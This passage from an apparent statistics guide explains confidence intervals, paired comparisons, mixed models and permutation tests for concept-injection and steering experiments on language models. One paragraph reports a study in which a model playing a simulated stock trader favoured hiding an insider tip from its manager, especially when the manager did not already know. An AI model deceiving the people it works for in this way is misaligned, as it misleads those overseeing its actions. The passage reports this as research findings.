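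Another symptom is a warning that the fit has not converged, meaning that the software stopped without confirming that it had found the best values. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) analysed 5,940 attempts at 132 tasks and got this warning for its main model. The paper argues that the fit stopped close enough to the best values to be usable. That may well be right, and refitting the model with a different algorithm would test it by showing whether the estimates change.

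In Bayesian fits, the random walk can get stuck when σ_concept is close to zero. Luettgau and colleagues recommend writing each effect as a(c) = σ_concept × z(c), where z(c) comes from a standard normal distribution. This leaves the model unchanged but makes the random walk less likely to get stuck.

The remaining objection to hierarchical models is the effort of specifying and checking them. Luettgau and colleagues themselves rate the difficulty of quality control as high. Computing time is negligible, since the slowest fit in the tests by Bowyer and colleagues took 0.2 seconds. For one average over equal-sized clusters, a t interval on the cluster rates takes a minute and is hard to get wrong. A hierarchical model is worth the effort when clusters have very unequal numbers of trials, when several kinds of cluster are crossed, or when the researcher wants estimates for individual concepts.

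### Checking the model

Before fitting the model, the researcher runs a prior predictive check, simulating data from the priors alone to see whether the data are plausible. A Normal(0, 10) prior on the intercept gives a 77% probability that the typical concept's rate is below 5% or above 95%, even though the prior seems vague. With Normal(0, 1.5), that probability is 5%.

After the fit, the researcher has to check that the computation worked. For a random walk, HiBayES runs four separate chains and compares them. A statistic called R-hat should be very close to 1.00, which means that the chains agree, and there should be no divergences, which are steps where the numerical calculation broke down. For importance sampling, the danger is that a few draws carry nearly all the weight. The number of draws that effectively count is

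effective draws = 1 / (sum of squared weights), with the weights scaled to add up to 1

More data make this worse, because fewer draws from the prior land in the range the data support. With 500 concepts, only a few dozen of the 10,000 draws would count, so the researcher should take far more draws or switch to a random walk.

Prior sensitivity is easy to test by refitting the model with other reasonable priors, especially on the variances. For d, one could compare the Gamma(1, 1) prior of Bowyer and colleagues with the Gamma(1, 0.1) prior that HiBayES uses for a similar parameter. The first implies a median ρ of 0.59 and the second 0.13. If the interval for the average rate changes noticeably between the two priors, the paper should report both intervals.

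A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model can reproduce the data. The researcher simulates new datasets from the model and plots them beside the real one. With the quick estimate of Beta(0.23, 0.32), we would expect 2.9 of ten vectors to have no detections and 1.6 to have 20 out of 20. The observed counts are 3 and 1. A model that gives every vector the same 42% rate would produce no detections for only about one vector in 54,000, so it clearly fails the check.

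The 500 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* allow a rough check on a larger scale. If the ± 1.5 reported with the 38.2% detection rate is one standard error, the concepts' rates have a standard deviation of about 34 points, which corresponds to Beta(0.43, 0.69). Under that distribution, with 100 trials per concept, Gemma would never detect about 10% of concepts and would detect another 10% at least 90% of the time. The actual shares were 13% and 11%, so a two-parameter, U-shaped Beta distribution describes real detection rates quite well.

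A model can pass this check and still omit a level of clustering. Of the 500 concepts, 450 came from 20 semantic categories, and if Gemma does better on some categories than others, the concepts aren't independent draws. The researcher can simulate data from the fitted model, compute the average rate for each category, and see whether the real averages vary more than the simulated ones. If they do, the model should include a random effect for category, which will widen the interval for concepts in general.

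## Tests of which intervals reach their stated coverage

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of experiments. Researchers can't check this on real results because they don't know the true value, so they check it in simulations, where they choose the true value.

### How a coverage simulation works

1. Choose a true detection rate and, for clustered data, how much the concepts differ.
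2. Use random numbers to generate a dataset with these properties.
3. Compute the interval from that dataset alone.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and count how often the interval contains the true rate.

The result is an estimate of the coverage c, with its own standard error:

standard error of the coverage = √( c(1 − c) / number of datasets )

For a coverage of 95%, that is 1.5 points with 200 datasets and 0.7 points with 1,000.

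Coverage alone isn't enough to rank methods, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true rate. Among methods with the right coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is best. The results also depend on the choices in the first step, since the same method can work well at a true rate of 50% and badly at 2%.

Some researchers base the simulation on real results. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the maths evaluation platform MathArena, fits a success probability to each question and takes the average of these probabilities as the true value. It then simulates new answers to the same questions, so it tests intervals for a fixed set of questions.

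### Independent trials

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100% and generated 200 datasets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials. With 100 trials, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The percentile bootstrap's coverage also fell short of 95%, while coverage for the Wilson interval and the Beta posterior stayed close to 95% at every size.

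Much of the Wald interval's shortfall in coverage comes from datasets with no detections or no misses, where the interval has zero width. If all true rates are equally likely, every number of detections from 0 to n is equally likely too, so a fraction 2 / (n + 1) of datasets with n trials give a zero-width interval. That is 2% for 100 trials, 18% for ten and 50% for three.

The Beta posterior was guaranteed to succeed because the true rates came from the same prior that the analysis used. Under that condition, a 95% posterior interval contains the true rate in exactly 95% of datasets on average. The appendix has a more informative test, in which the true rates cluster around 17%, 50% or 83%, or are fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. With few trials, a mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but this effect shrank quickly with more data.

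In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a harder test for evalstats, an open-source Python package that chooses an interval method automatically. The test used 12 fixed true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 points |
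| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18 points |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 21 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 points |

The Wald interval does worse here because seven of the 12 rates are within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. At a true rate of 2%, 74% of datasets with 15 trials contain no detections. On small samples from real benchmarks, the Wald interval had 90.6% coverage and the Wilson interval had 95.8%.

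The Beta posterior interval's coverage at extreme rates can also be well below its average. With ten trials and a true rate of 2%, even one detection puts the lower limit at 2.3%, so the interval misses the true rate in about 18% of datasets. False-alarm rates are usually close to zero, so the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are safer for them.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for single yes/no rates and warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. When two conditions share items and the outcomes are yes or no, evalstats uses an interval by Bonett and Price. The lowest coverage of this interval was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

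The Jeffreys interval, which comes from a Beta posterior whose prior favours rates near 0% and 100%, did slightly better than the Wilson interval on a score that combines width and coverage. Arawjo still chose the Wilson interval, preferring frequentist methods, which use no prior, because users find priors hard to set, some Bayesian intervals were too wide, many Bayesian methods need more computing, and part of the audience expects frequentist results. Arawjo also sees advantages in Bayesian methods, and evalstats uses one for paired ratings on a five-point scale.

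### Detection rates as the data

Arawjo leaves the validation of intervals for repeated runs to future work, so none of these tests covers nested trials directly. One comes close because it computes intervals for the average of scores between 0 and 1, and the detection rates of concept vectors are such scores. Some of the simulated scores also cluster at both ends of that range, as the rates of the ten vectors do.

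Across all the simulated distributions, the ordinary t interval covered 87.9% with 15 scores and 94.0% with 100, and its lowest coverage was 38%. Arawjo recommends computing the t interval on the log-odds scale instead. That version covered 95.4% with 15 scores, and its lowest coverage was 90.4%. The usual formula is

log-odds interval = log-odds of the average ± t × standard error / [p(1 − p)]

For the ten vectors, this is −0.32 ± 2.26 × 0.132 / 0.244, or −1.55 to 0.90. Converted back to rates, the interval runs from 17.6% to 71.1%. Unlike the ordinary t interval, it can't extend below 0% or above 100%.

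### Was the clustered test fair?

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, using the beta-binomial model to give each cluster its own rate. Only the Bayesian interval from that model had the stated coverage at every size. Intervals that ignored the clusters failed, as did the normal interval with a clustered standard error.

The Bayesian method had the same guarantee as before, because both the overall rate θ and the concentration parameter d came from the priors used in the fit. Simulations in the appendix remove part of this advantage by drawing θ from other distributions or fixing it, with 3,000 datasets for each fixed value. Coverage stayed close to ideal, which is good evidence that the uniform prior on θ does little harm. But d still came from the prior used in the fit, which favours a high ρ, so the results provide little evidence about coverage for data with a ρ of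 0.05.

The clustered normal interval was also at a disadvantage because it used the normal multiplier of 1.96, without the k / (k − 1) correction or the t distribution. Omitting these makes intervals too narrow when there are few clusters, but the multiplier matters much less when there are many. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) simulated 10,000 observations in at least 100 clusters, and its cluster-robust normal intervals reached 95% coverage.

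Bowyer and colleagues showed that their model beats an uncorrected method on small datasets, but they did not show that it beats a corrected one. They wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist method for such data. However, Korn and Graubard had published an interval for clustered surveys in 1998, based on the effective sample size.

Bowyer and colleagues tried t intervals for the difference between two models with independent questions. Coverage improved, but they rejected the intervals because some were more than 100 points wide when there were few questions, and an interval from 0% to 100% would always contain the true value. That argument applies to a single rate, but a difference can lie anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so only an interval 200 points wide is completely uninformative.

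### Five to fifty clusters

Anglin tested the corrected interval on samples from a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. A program classified each person's texts correctly at a rate specific to that person. The rates averaged 90%, and ρ was about 0.11. Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each number of people from 5 to 50, with about 3 or 30 texts per person.

With 30 texts per person, an interval that ignored the nesting covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. The design effect here is about 4.3, for which the error-rate formula predicts 66% coverage.

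The table shows the results for 20 people with 30 texts each. The Agresti-Coull interval is a simplified Wilson interval that adds two successes and two failures to the data. In both bootstraps, Anglin added an imaginary person with one success and one failure, which keeps the interval from shrinking to a single point when every outcome is the same.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size | 93.0% |
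| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size and degrees of freedom | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with imaginary person | 91.7% |
| Nested bootstrap with imaginary person | 94.7% |

The Wilson interval with both adjustments also had coverage close to 95% throughout. The cluster bootstrap without the imaginary person had coverage below 90% when there were fewer than 20 people.

The nested bootstrap did well partly by coincidence, because two errors roughly cancel. It counts the variation between texts twice, which makes the interval about 10% too wide in this design, but a percentile interval with 20 clusters is about 9% too narrow. With three texts per person, the double counting adds about 30% to the width, and Anglin did find the nested bootstrap too conservative there. For the ten concept vectors, it adds less than 2%, far too little to offset the narrowing from having only ten clusters. Anglin's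 advice to use the nested bootstrap therefore doesn't apply to data with a high ρ.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) includes a test that is closer to the case of the ten vectors. The test draws samples of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates maths problems from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. The full benchmark serves as the population. When every problem in a sample had its own template, intervals that ignored the templates had 99% coverage. When the problems came from only ten templates, coverage fell to 54%, although the intervals were about as wide.

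| Sample | Coverage of the template bootstrap | Expected for normally distributed template rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 templates × 2 problems | 97% | 94% |
| 20 templates × 5 problems | 93% | 93% |
| 10 templates × 10 problems | 85% | 90% |

The last column comes from the t distribution and isn't in the paper. The paper's correction for ten templates implies a ρ of about 0.74, slightly above the 0.65 of the ten vectors. Having only ten clusters explains about half of the ten-point shortfall in coverage. The rest probably comes from template rates that are far from normally distributed. The ten vectors' rates are also far from normal, so the ordinary t interval might fall somewhat short of 95% for them too.

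The same paper resampled code repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Coverage fell from 91% to zero as the number of repositories in each part of the sample fell from eight to one. With a single repository, every bootstrap draw is the same, so the interval has zero width.

### Narrower intervals from mixed models

NIST compared interval widths for 22 models evaluated on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The comparison included the simple average, the mixed model and a regression-free method. Like the simple average, the regression-free method averages the question scores, but it uses repeated trials on each question and computes the error according to the claim being made.

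On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average gave wider intervals than the regression-free method for both benchmark and generalized accuracy. The mixed model, which NIST used only for generalized accuracy, gave the narrowest intervals. The estimates were similar.

A narrower interval is an improvement only if it still reaches its stated coverage, and real benchmark data can't be used to check that for similar questions in general. NIST also used simulated data, and concludes that mixed models are more efficient "when well specified", that is, when their assumptions fit. With one language model and equal numbers of replies per concept, a mixed model uses no more data than a t interval on the concept rates, so any gain in precision would have to come from its assumptions about how those rates are distributed.

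### Crossed concepts and prompts

None of these simulations crosses concepts with prompts, and a brief literature search found no others that do. The evidence about crossed designs is therefore mostly theoretical. It includes a proof that resampling rows and columns separately overstates the variance.

Studies with crossed data often use nested methods. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) has 53 "runners" that share a set of test cases. Its bootstrap redraws the runners, then redraws the cases separately within each one. The paper acknowledges that this is not a full crossed resample. A case that is hard for every runner shifts all their results together, and redrawing the cases separately largely averages out that shift.

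Until such simulations exist, a researcher can run one for a particular design. The simplest way is to fit a mixed model to the data, use it to generate a few thousand datasets with the same numbers of concepts, prompts and replies, and count how often each method's interval contains the fitted model's average rate. A small number of prompts gives only a rough estimate of how much prompts differ, so the researcher should repeat the simulation with larger and smaller differences between prompts.

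### The methods side by side

The cluster numbers in the table are rough guides from the simulations and guidelines, and unequal clusters require higher numbers. The zero-counts column describes a dataset with no detections.

| Method | Main assumption | Clusters needed | Crossed designs | Zero counts | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, all trials | Trials are independent | Not applicable | No | Works | One line of code |
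| Wilson, adjusted for effective sample size and degrees of freedom | Same ρ in every cluster | 5 or more at ρ near 0.1, untested at high ρ | No | Needs a ρ from elsewhere | A few lines |
| Cluster-robust with t | Independent clusters, roughly normal rates | About 20, fewer if rates are near normal | Two-way version, with many clusters of both kinds | Zero width | One line |
| Cluster bootstrap, percentile | Independent clusters | 20 to 50 | Yes, slightly too wide in large samples | Zero width | A short loop |
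| Wild cluster bootstrap | Rates symmetric around their average | At least 6 | Not in its simple form | Zero width | A short loop |
| Bayesian beta-binomial | Rates follow a Beta distribution | 5 or more, prior matters below about 20 | No | Works, depends on prior | About ten lines |
| Bayesian logistic mixed model | Normal effects on the log-odds scale | 5 or more of each kind, prior matters below about 20 | Yes | Works, depends on prior | Model fitting and checks |

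The next table gives the 95% intervals for the ten concept vectors. The beta-binomial interval uses the priors of Bowyer and colleagues.

| Claim | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors A to J only | Separate binomial error for each vector | 37.8% to 46.2% |
| Concepts in general, wrongly treating trials as independent | Wilson, 200 trials | 35.4% to 48.9% |
| Concepts in general | Bayesian beta-binomial | 21% to 63% |
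| Concepts in general | Cluster bootstrap, percentile | 18% to 67% |
| Concepts in general | Wilson, both adjustments | 19.1% to 69.0% |
| Concepts in general | t interval on the log-odds scale | 17.6% to 71.1% |
| Concepts in general | Cluster-robust with t | 12.2% to 71.8% |
| Concepts in general | Wild cluster bootstrap | 10% to 72.5% |

For independent trials, the evidence clearly favours the Wilson interval over the Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap. For claims about concepts in general, a method that adjusts for the number of clusters is better than the percentile bootstrap when there are fewer than about 20 clusters.

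It is still unclear which of the remaining methods is best for data like the ten vectors. Anglin simulated data with a low ρ and didn't test a Bayesian interval, while Bowyer and colleagues simulated data with a high ρ but didn't test a corrected frequentist interval. The beta-binomial interval is the narrowest in the table for concepts in general, but its extra precision depends on the Beta distribution and the priors. A researcher who doesn't want to defend those assumptions can use the adjusted Wilson interval or the t interval on the log-odds scale, which give nearly the same result here. With any of the six intervals that account for clustering, ten concepts are not enough to show whether the model detects most concepts or only a minority.

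## Comparing conditions on the same concepts and prompts

Ten concepts can be enough to show that one condition gives a higher detection rate than another, even though they are too few to estimate the average rate precisely. Most claims in interpretability are comparisons of this kind. Researchers compare a steered model, whose activations they have shifted along a vector, with an unsteered one, a real concept vector with a random one, or one layer with another. Using the same concepts in both conditions removes most of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of concepts.

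The reason is simple subtraction. Suppose a researcher tests each vector under two wordings of the prompt. For any one vector,

rate under wording 1 = overall average + this vector's level + luck in sampling

rate under wording 2 = overall average + effect of wording 2 + this vector's level + luck in sampling

Vector A has a high level and vector J a low one, but each level appears in both lines, so subtracting one line from the other leaves only the effect and the luck. Ten different words might have a much higher or lower average rate and still show about the same difference between the wordings.

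### A second wording for the ten vectors

The researcher writes a second version of the prompt and samples another 20 replies for each vector.

| Concept vector | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1, detections in 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 of 200 |
| Wording 2, detections in 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 of 200 |
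| Difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The rate rises from 42% to 49.5%, a difference of 7.5 points. If we treat all 400 trials as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√( 0.42 × 0.58 / 200 + 0.495 × 0.505 / 200 ) = 5.0 points

and the 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 17.2 points. It includes zero, so the researcher would report no clear effect. Yet no vector did worse under the second wording, and seven did better.

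Miller gives the formula that uses this information. Let dᵢ be the difference between two models' scores on question i, d̄ the average difference and n the number of questions:

paired standard error = √( sum of (dᵢ − d̄)² / [n(n − 1)] )

When trials are repeated, we first average the replies for each vector under each wording. Then dᵢ is the difference between a vector's two rates, and n is the number of vectors. Here n is 10 and the mean difference is 7.5 points. With rates written as proportions, the squared deviations from that mean sum to 0.03625, so the standard error is √(0.03625 / 90), or 2.0 points. The t multiplier for nine degrees of freedom is 2.26, so the 95% interval runs from 3.0 to 12.0 points.

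Here the naive analysis misses a real effect, whereas it can produce false findings when each condition has its own clusters. The naive formula counts the large differences between vectors as noise in both conditions, although these differences cancel when the conditions are compared.

Miller also writes the paired error in terms of the two separate errors and the correlation r between the two sets of scores:

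paired variance = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

The separate errors are 13.2 and 13.5 points, and r is 0.989, so nearly all of the error cancels in the paired difference. Miller therefore recommends that papers publish the correlation, because readers can't work out the paired error from two separate error bars. Checking whether the error bars overlap is no substitute, because it ignores the correlation. The t intervals for the two wordings, 12% to 72% and 19% to 80%, overlap almost completely.

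| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 independent trials | 5.0 points | −2.2 to 17.2 |
| Two unrelated sets of ten vectors | 18.9 points | −32 to 47 |
| Paired by vector | 2.0 points | 3.0 to 12.0 |
| Luck in sampling replies only | 3.0 points | 1.6 to 13.4 |

The last row describes vectors A to J alone, and its interval should normally be the narrowest valid one. The paired interval is narrower here because the ten differences happen to be unusually similar. Their standard deviation is 6.3 points, while random variation in sampling the replies would by itself produce about 9.6. Ten differences can easily be this similar by chance, but it would be prudent to report the wider interval, 1.6 to 13.4, which leads to the same conclusion.

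Pairing requires running both conditions through the same pipeline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steered a model on 50 test prompts and also ran each prompt with the steering strength set to zero. The original unsteered responses came from different serving software, so the zero-strength run separates the software's effect from the steering vector's.

### Two wordings are two prompts

The interval of 3.0 to 12.0 applies to new concepts but not to new wordings, because each condition has only one prompt. If the second prompt is friendlier than the first, we can't conclude that friendly prompts work better, since any other difference between the two texts could explain the gap. Supporting that conclusion would take several friendly prompts and several neutral ones, and the prompts would then be a second kind of cluster.

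Published results show how much a single wording can matter. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in the larger Qwen3-235B. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, studied a simulated stock trader that had received an insider tip. Gemma 4 26B favoured hiding the tip more strongly when its manager didn't already know about it. The difference averaged 33 points, but it was 59 points when the question was framed positively and 8 points when it was framed negatively. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the two figures were 25 points and 1 point. A study with only one framing could not have detected the effect of framing, and Shkolnikov warns against quoting the averages without it.

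Shkolnikov's bootstrap keeps pairs intact by resampling whole scenarios, each with all its conditions. Resampling each condition separately would lose the benefit of pairing.

### Steering that works on some inputs and backfires on others

Subtraction removes each concept's level, but the effect itself can differ from concept to concept. A full description of one vector's difference is

difference = average effect + this vector's departure from the average effect + luck in sampling

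More replies reduce the luck. Only more concepts reduce the error from the middle term.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this variation on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. They added a steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and for each question fitted a line to the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour. The slope is positive if steering worked on that question and negative if it backfired. Steering backfired on some questions for every behaviour, and on almost half the questions in several sets. They computed the preference from the model's internal scores for the two answers, so randomness in sampling answers can't explain the spread.

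One trivial cause was that some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labeled "A" and others when it was labeled "B", although the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data. A test set that always gave the intended answer the same label could therefore make a vector look far more or less effective than it is.

The two models in that study, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, are old. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the same steering method on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B and found a partial predictor of reliability. The method averages many activation differences, one for each training example, to make a steering vector. Steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions. This helps researchers guess which vectors will behave erratically, but they still need to measure the effect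 on many inputs.

An effect can also vary across concepts on one scale but be roughly constant on another. The second wording adds 15 points for D, E and F but nothing for A or J. In log-odds, the shifts for D, E, F and G are 0.69, 0.61, 0.77 and 0.81. A wording that roughly doubles the odds of detection for every concept would produce this pattern.

### Random intercepts and random slopes

A mixed model for the comparison can treat the variation in two ways. Let x be 0 for the first wording and 1 for the second:

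log-odds of detection = μ + a(c) + [β + s(c)] × x

As before, a(c) is the random intercept, the level of concept c. The average effect is β, and s(c) is the random slope, the difference between the effect on concept c and that average. In lme4, `wording + (1 | concept)` specifies random intercepts only, and `wording + (1 + wording | concept)` adds the slopes.

Leaving out the slopes means assuming that the second wording shifts every concept by the same amount. The model then treats 200 pairs of replies as 200 pieces of evidence about β, although they cover only ten concepts. Suppose the second wording had no effect on average, but raised some concepts' rates and lowered others', with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten concepts, this variation alone would give the average difference a standard error of 20 / √10, or 6.3 points. Combined with the 3.0 points from sampling replies, the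 standard error would be 7.0. A model without slopes would give a standard error of roughly 3.0, producing a significant effect in about 40% of experiments. With 200 replies per concept, that would rise to 77%, because the model's standard error would shrink while the true standard error would hardly change.

The naive analysis, which treats the 400 trials as independent, doesn't always overstate the uncertainty. Its figure of 5.0 points is too large for the second wording, but it would be too small if the true effects varied between concepts by more than about 12 points.

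*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) tested such models in simulated psychology experiments with 24 people and 12 or 24 words, where every person and every word appeared in both conditions. When there was no real effect, models with only random intercepts gave false positives in 44% of experiments with 12 words and 50% of those with 24. Models with slopes for both people and words did so in about 6%. Even an old-fashioned test that ignored the words did better than the intercepts-only model, with false positives in 18% and 14%.

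Barr and colleagues therefore recommend the maximal model, which has a random slope for every kind of cluster that appears in both conditions. If every concept is run with every prompt, both with and without steering, the steering effect needs a random slope for concepts and another for prompts. A comparison of food words with animal words has no random slope for concepts, because each word belongs to only one category.

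### What the maximal model costs

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, argue that this protection reduces the power to detect real effects. They simulated experiments with 50 people, 20 words and a real effect that was the same for everyone. The maximal model detected the effect in 36% of experiments, and the intercepts-only model detected it in 46%. When there was no effect, the maximal model gave false positives in only 3% of experiments, which is stricter than the 5% level requires.

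Their alternative is to start with the maximal model and remove slopes one at a time until the fit becomes clearly worse. They set the threshold for this test at 0.2, which keeps doubtful slopes more often than the usual 0.05. When effects varied only slightly between people and words, this procedure detected more real effects than the maximal model. At worst, its false-positive rate was not much higher than the maximal model's.

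Barr and colleagues already distrusted this kind of selection for testing hypotheses planned in advance, because a small dataset often can't show that slopes vary even when they do, and because a researcher who can choose among several models can choose the one that gives the desired p-value. Matuschek and colleagues reply that any analysis involves checking assumptions against the data, and ask researchers to publish their data and code so that others can try the alternatives.

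Each side is right about its own simulations, but the steering results suggest that interpretability experiments are more like Barr's. An intervention that helps half the inputs and harms the other half has large slope variance, and leaving out slopes does the most damage when that variance is large. The power lost by including slopes is also easier to recover than in psychology, because interpretability researchers can usually extract another twenty vectors, while psychologists have to recruit more people.

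With one kind of cluster and equal numbers of replies, there is little need to decide whether to include a random slope, because the paired t interval on the ten differences already allows the effect to vary between concepts. The ten vectors also show the weakness of using a selection procedure to decide. Their differences vary less than expected from chance alone, so the procedure would drop the slope, even though ten concepts can't establish that the effect is the same for all concepts.

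### Subtracting the false alarms

Control trials have no injected concept, so they can't be paired by concept. They are still needed, because a model that always says yes would detect every injection. Lindsey therefore summarises each model by its success rate minus its false-positive rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* shows why the subtraction is necessary. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one.

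The detection rate varies with the choice of concepts, and the false-alarm rate with the choice of prompts. With a single fixed prompt, only sampling luck affects the controls, and the variances of the two rates add. If the first wording gave 2 false alarms in 100 control trials, the net rate would be 40 points, with a standard error of √(13.2² + 1.4²), or 13.2 points, almost none of which comes from the controls.

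That changes when we compare the net rates of two wordings, because pairing has removed most of the error from the detection side:

net effect = (detection 2 − detection 1) − (false alarms 2 − false alarms 1)

Suppose the first wording gave 1 false alarm in 100 control trials and the second gave 7. The net effect is then 7.5 − 6, or 1.5 points, with a standard error of √(2.0² + 1.0² + 2.6²), or 3.4 points. The second wording may only have made the model more likely to say yes overall. Most of the standard error comes from the control trials, so a researcher who plans a paired comparison needs many more of them than one who reports a single rate.

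Sometimes the result still holds after the adjustment. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Subtracting the increase in false alarms reduces the gain from 53 percentage points to 45.7.

When the outcome is whether the model names the injected concept, each concept can have its own baseline, which is the rate at which the model names it when a different concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their main model identified "programming" in 99.7% of the trials in which they injected it, but its baseline averaged 43%. The model identified "love" in only 38.9% of trials, but that was 8.1 times its baseline. Subtracting each concept's baseline gives 57 percentage points for "programming" and 34 for "love", and these net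 rates can again be paired by concept.

### Random vectors and missing replies

A random vector is a stricter control than no injection, because it shows whether the model reacts to the concept or to any disturbance. Researchers usually give the random vector the same length as the real one. Ferrara argues that this makes the test too easy, since a random direction tends to disturb the model's output less than a meaningful direction of equal length. Ferrara instead adjusted the random vector's strength until it changed the model's next-word probabilities as much as the real intervention did. The two effects matched to within about 1% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral 7B, the random vector still had about 40% more effect than the real one, so the comparison doesn't show whether that model reacts to the concept or to any disturbance of the same size.

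Pairs are also incomplete when one condition produces unusable replies. Ferrara measured discrimination with d′, which converts the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first, so zero means no discrimination. Over 11,216 complete pairs, d′ was 0.0039, with an interval of 0.0017 to 0.0062. The interval excludes zero, but the effect is far too small to be useful. When Ferrara counted unreadable answers as "no change detected" instead of dropping their pairs, d′ became −0.12. That shift is about 30 times the size of the original estimate, and the narrow interval does not account for it. Strong steering often garbles the output, so a paper should report the number of unusable replies in each condition and show the result under both rules.

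### Permutation tests that swap whole concepts

A permutation test doesn't require a formula for the standard error. If the wording makes no difference, the labels "wording 1" and "wording 2" are arbitrary, so the researcher can swap them repeatedly and count how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the observed one. The result depends on which labels the researcher swaps.

| What the researcher shuffles | Matching claim | p-value |
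|---|---|---|
| Labels of all 400 trials | None, since it ignores the concepts | 0.16 |
| Labels of the 40 trials within each vector | Vectors A to J only | 0.02 |
| Both labels of a whole vector at once | Concepts in general | 0.016 |

The last row uses every combination of swapping or not swapping each vector's two rates, where a swap reverses the sign of that vector's difference. Ten vectors give 1,024 combinations. Seven vectors have nonzero differences, all favouring the second wording, so the total is this large in either direction only if all seven keep their signs or all seven reverse. The other three, A, I and J, have differences of zero, so each of those two cases includes the 8 ways of swapping them. That makes 16 combinations out of 1,024, or 0.016. This method is the wild cluster bootstrap applied to differences, so it also assumes symmetry and needs at least six clusters, not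 counting those with a difference of zero.

The paired t test gives a smaller p-value, about 0.005, because it also uses how close the differences are to one another and treats them as normally distributed.

If each concept appears in only one condition, the researcher reassigns whole concepts to conditions. The earlier example gave each of two prompts five of the ten vectors. Two thirds of the possible splits produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.67. With three concepts per condition there are only ten splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however large the difference is.

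## Random seeds, extracted vectors and trained probes

A paired comparison removes the differences between concepts, but both conditions still use the same vectors and the same model. Extracting the vectors again or retraining the model might change the result. Papers often call such repetitions "seeds", after the number that starts a random number generator, but a seed can control very different parts of an experiment.

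### Four things called a seed

| What the seed controls | What a new seed changes | What repetition supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling a reply | The words of the reply | A claim about this vector on this model |
| Drawing the texts for a vector | The concept vector | A claim about the concept, whichever texts represent it |
| Starting weights of a probe or autoencoder | What the probe or autoencoder learns | A claim about this way of reading the model's activations |
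| Training the model | All the model's weights | A claim about models trained by this recipe |

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and describes each list of activations as a mixture of a few of them. Researchers hope each feature stands for one understandable concept.

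*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) uses one seed to set both the autoencoder's starting weights and the text samples for training and evaluation. Training went similarly with two seeds. If it hadn't, it would have been impossible to tell whether the weights or the text caused the difference.

A new sampling seed changes nothing when the model always gives its highest-scoring answer, as in the experiments of Zou and colleagues. In one experiment, they copied the outputs of some attention heads from a run with an injection at one position, and the outputs of other heads from a run with an injection at a different position. Qwen3-4B reported the position from the second run in 38.0% of 1,620,000 trials. The Wilson interval is 37.9% to 38.1%, while a bootstrap that redraws the ten positions gives 32.3% to 42.6%. Neither method redraws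 the 100 concepts or the 30 groups of words in the prompts, so neither interval shows how the rate would vary with new ones.

### Redrawing the texts behind a vector

In concept injection, the vector for "bread" usually comes from one prompt about bread and a set of baseline words. One prompt gives the researcher nothing to redraw, so measuring the extraction error requires several texts per concept, such as twenty wordings of "Tell me about bread". The researcher then repeats the whole experiment:

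1. Draw twenty texts with replacement from each concept's twenty, and redraw the baseline words in the same way.
2. Extract the vectors again.
3. Rerun the trials with the new vectors.
4. Record the detection rate, and repeat from the first step.

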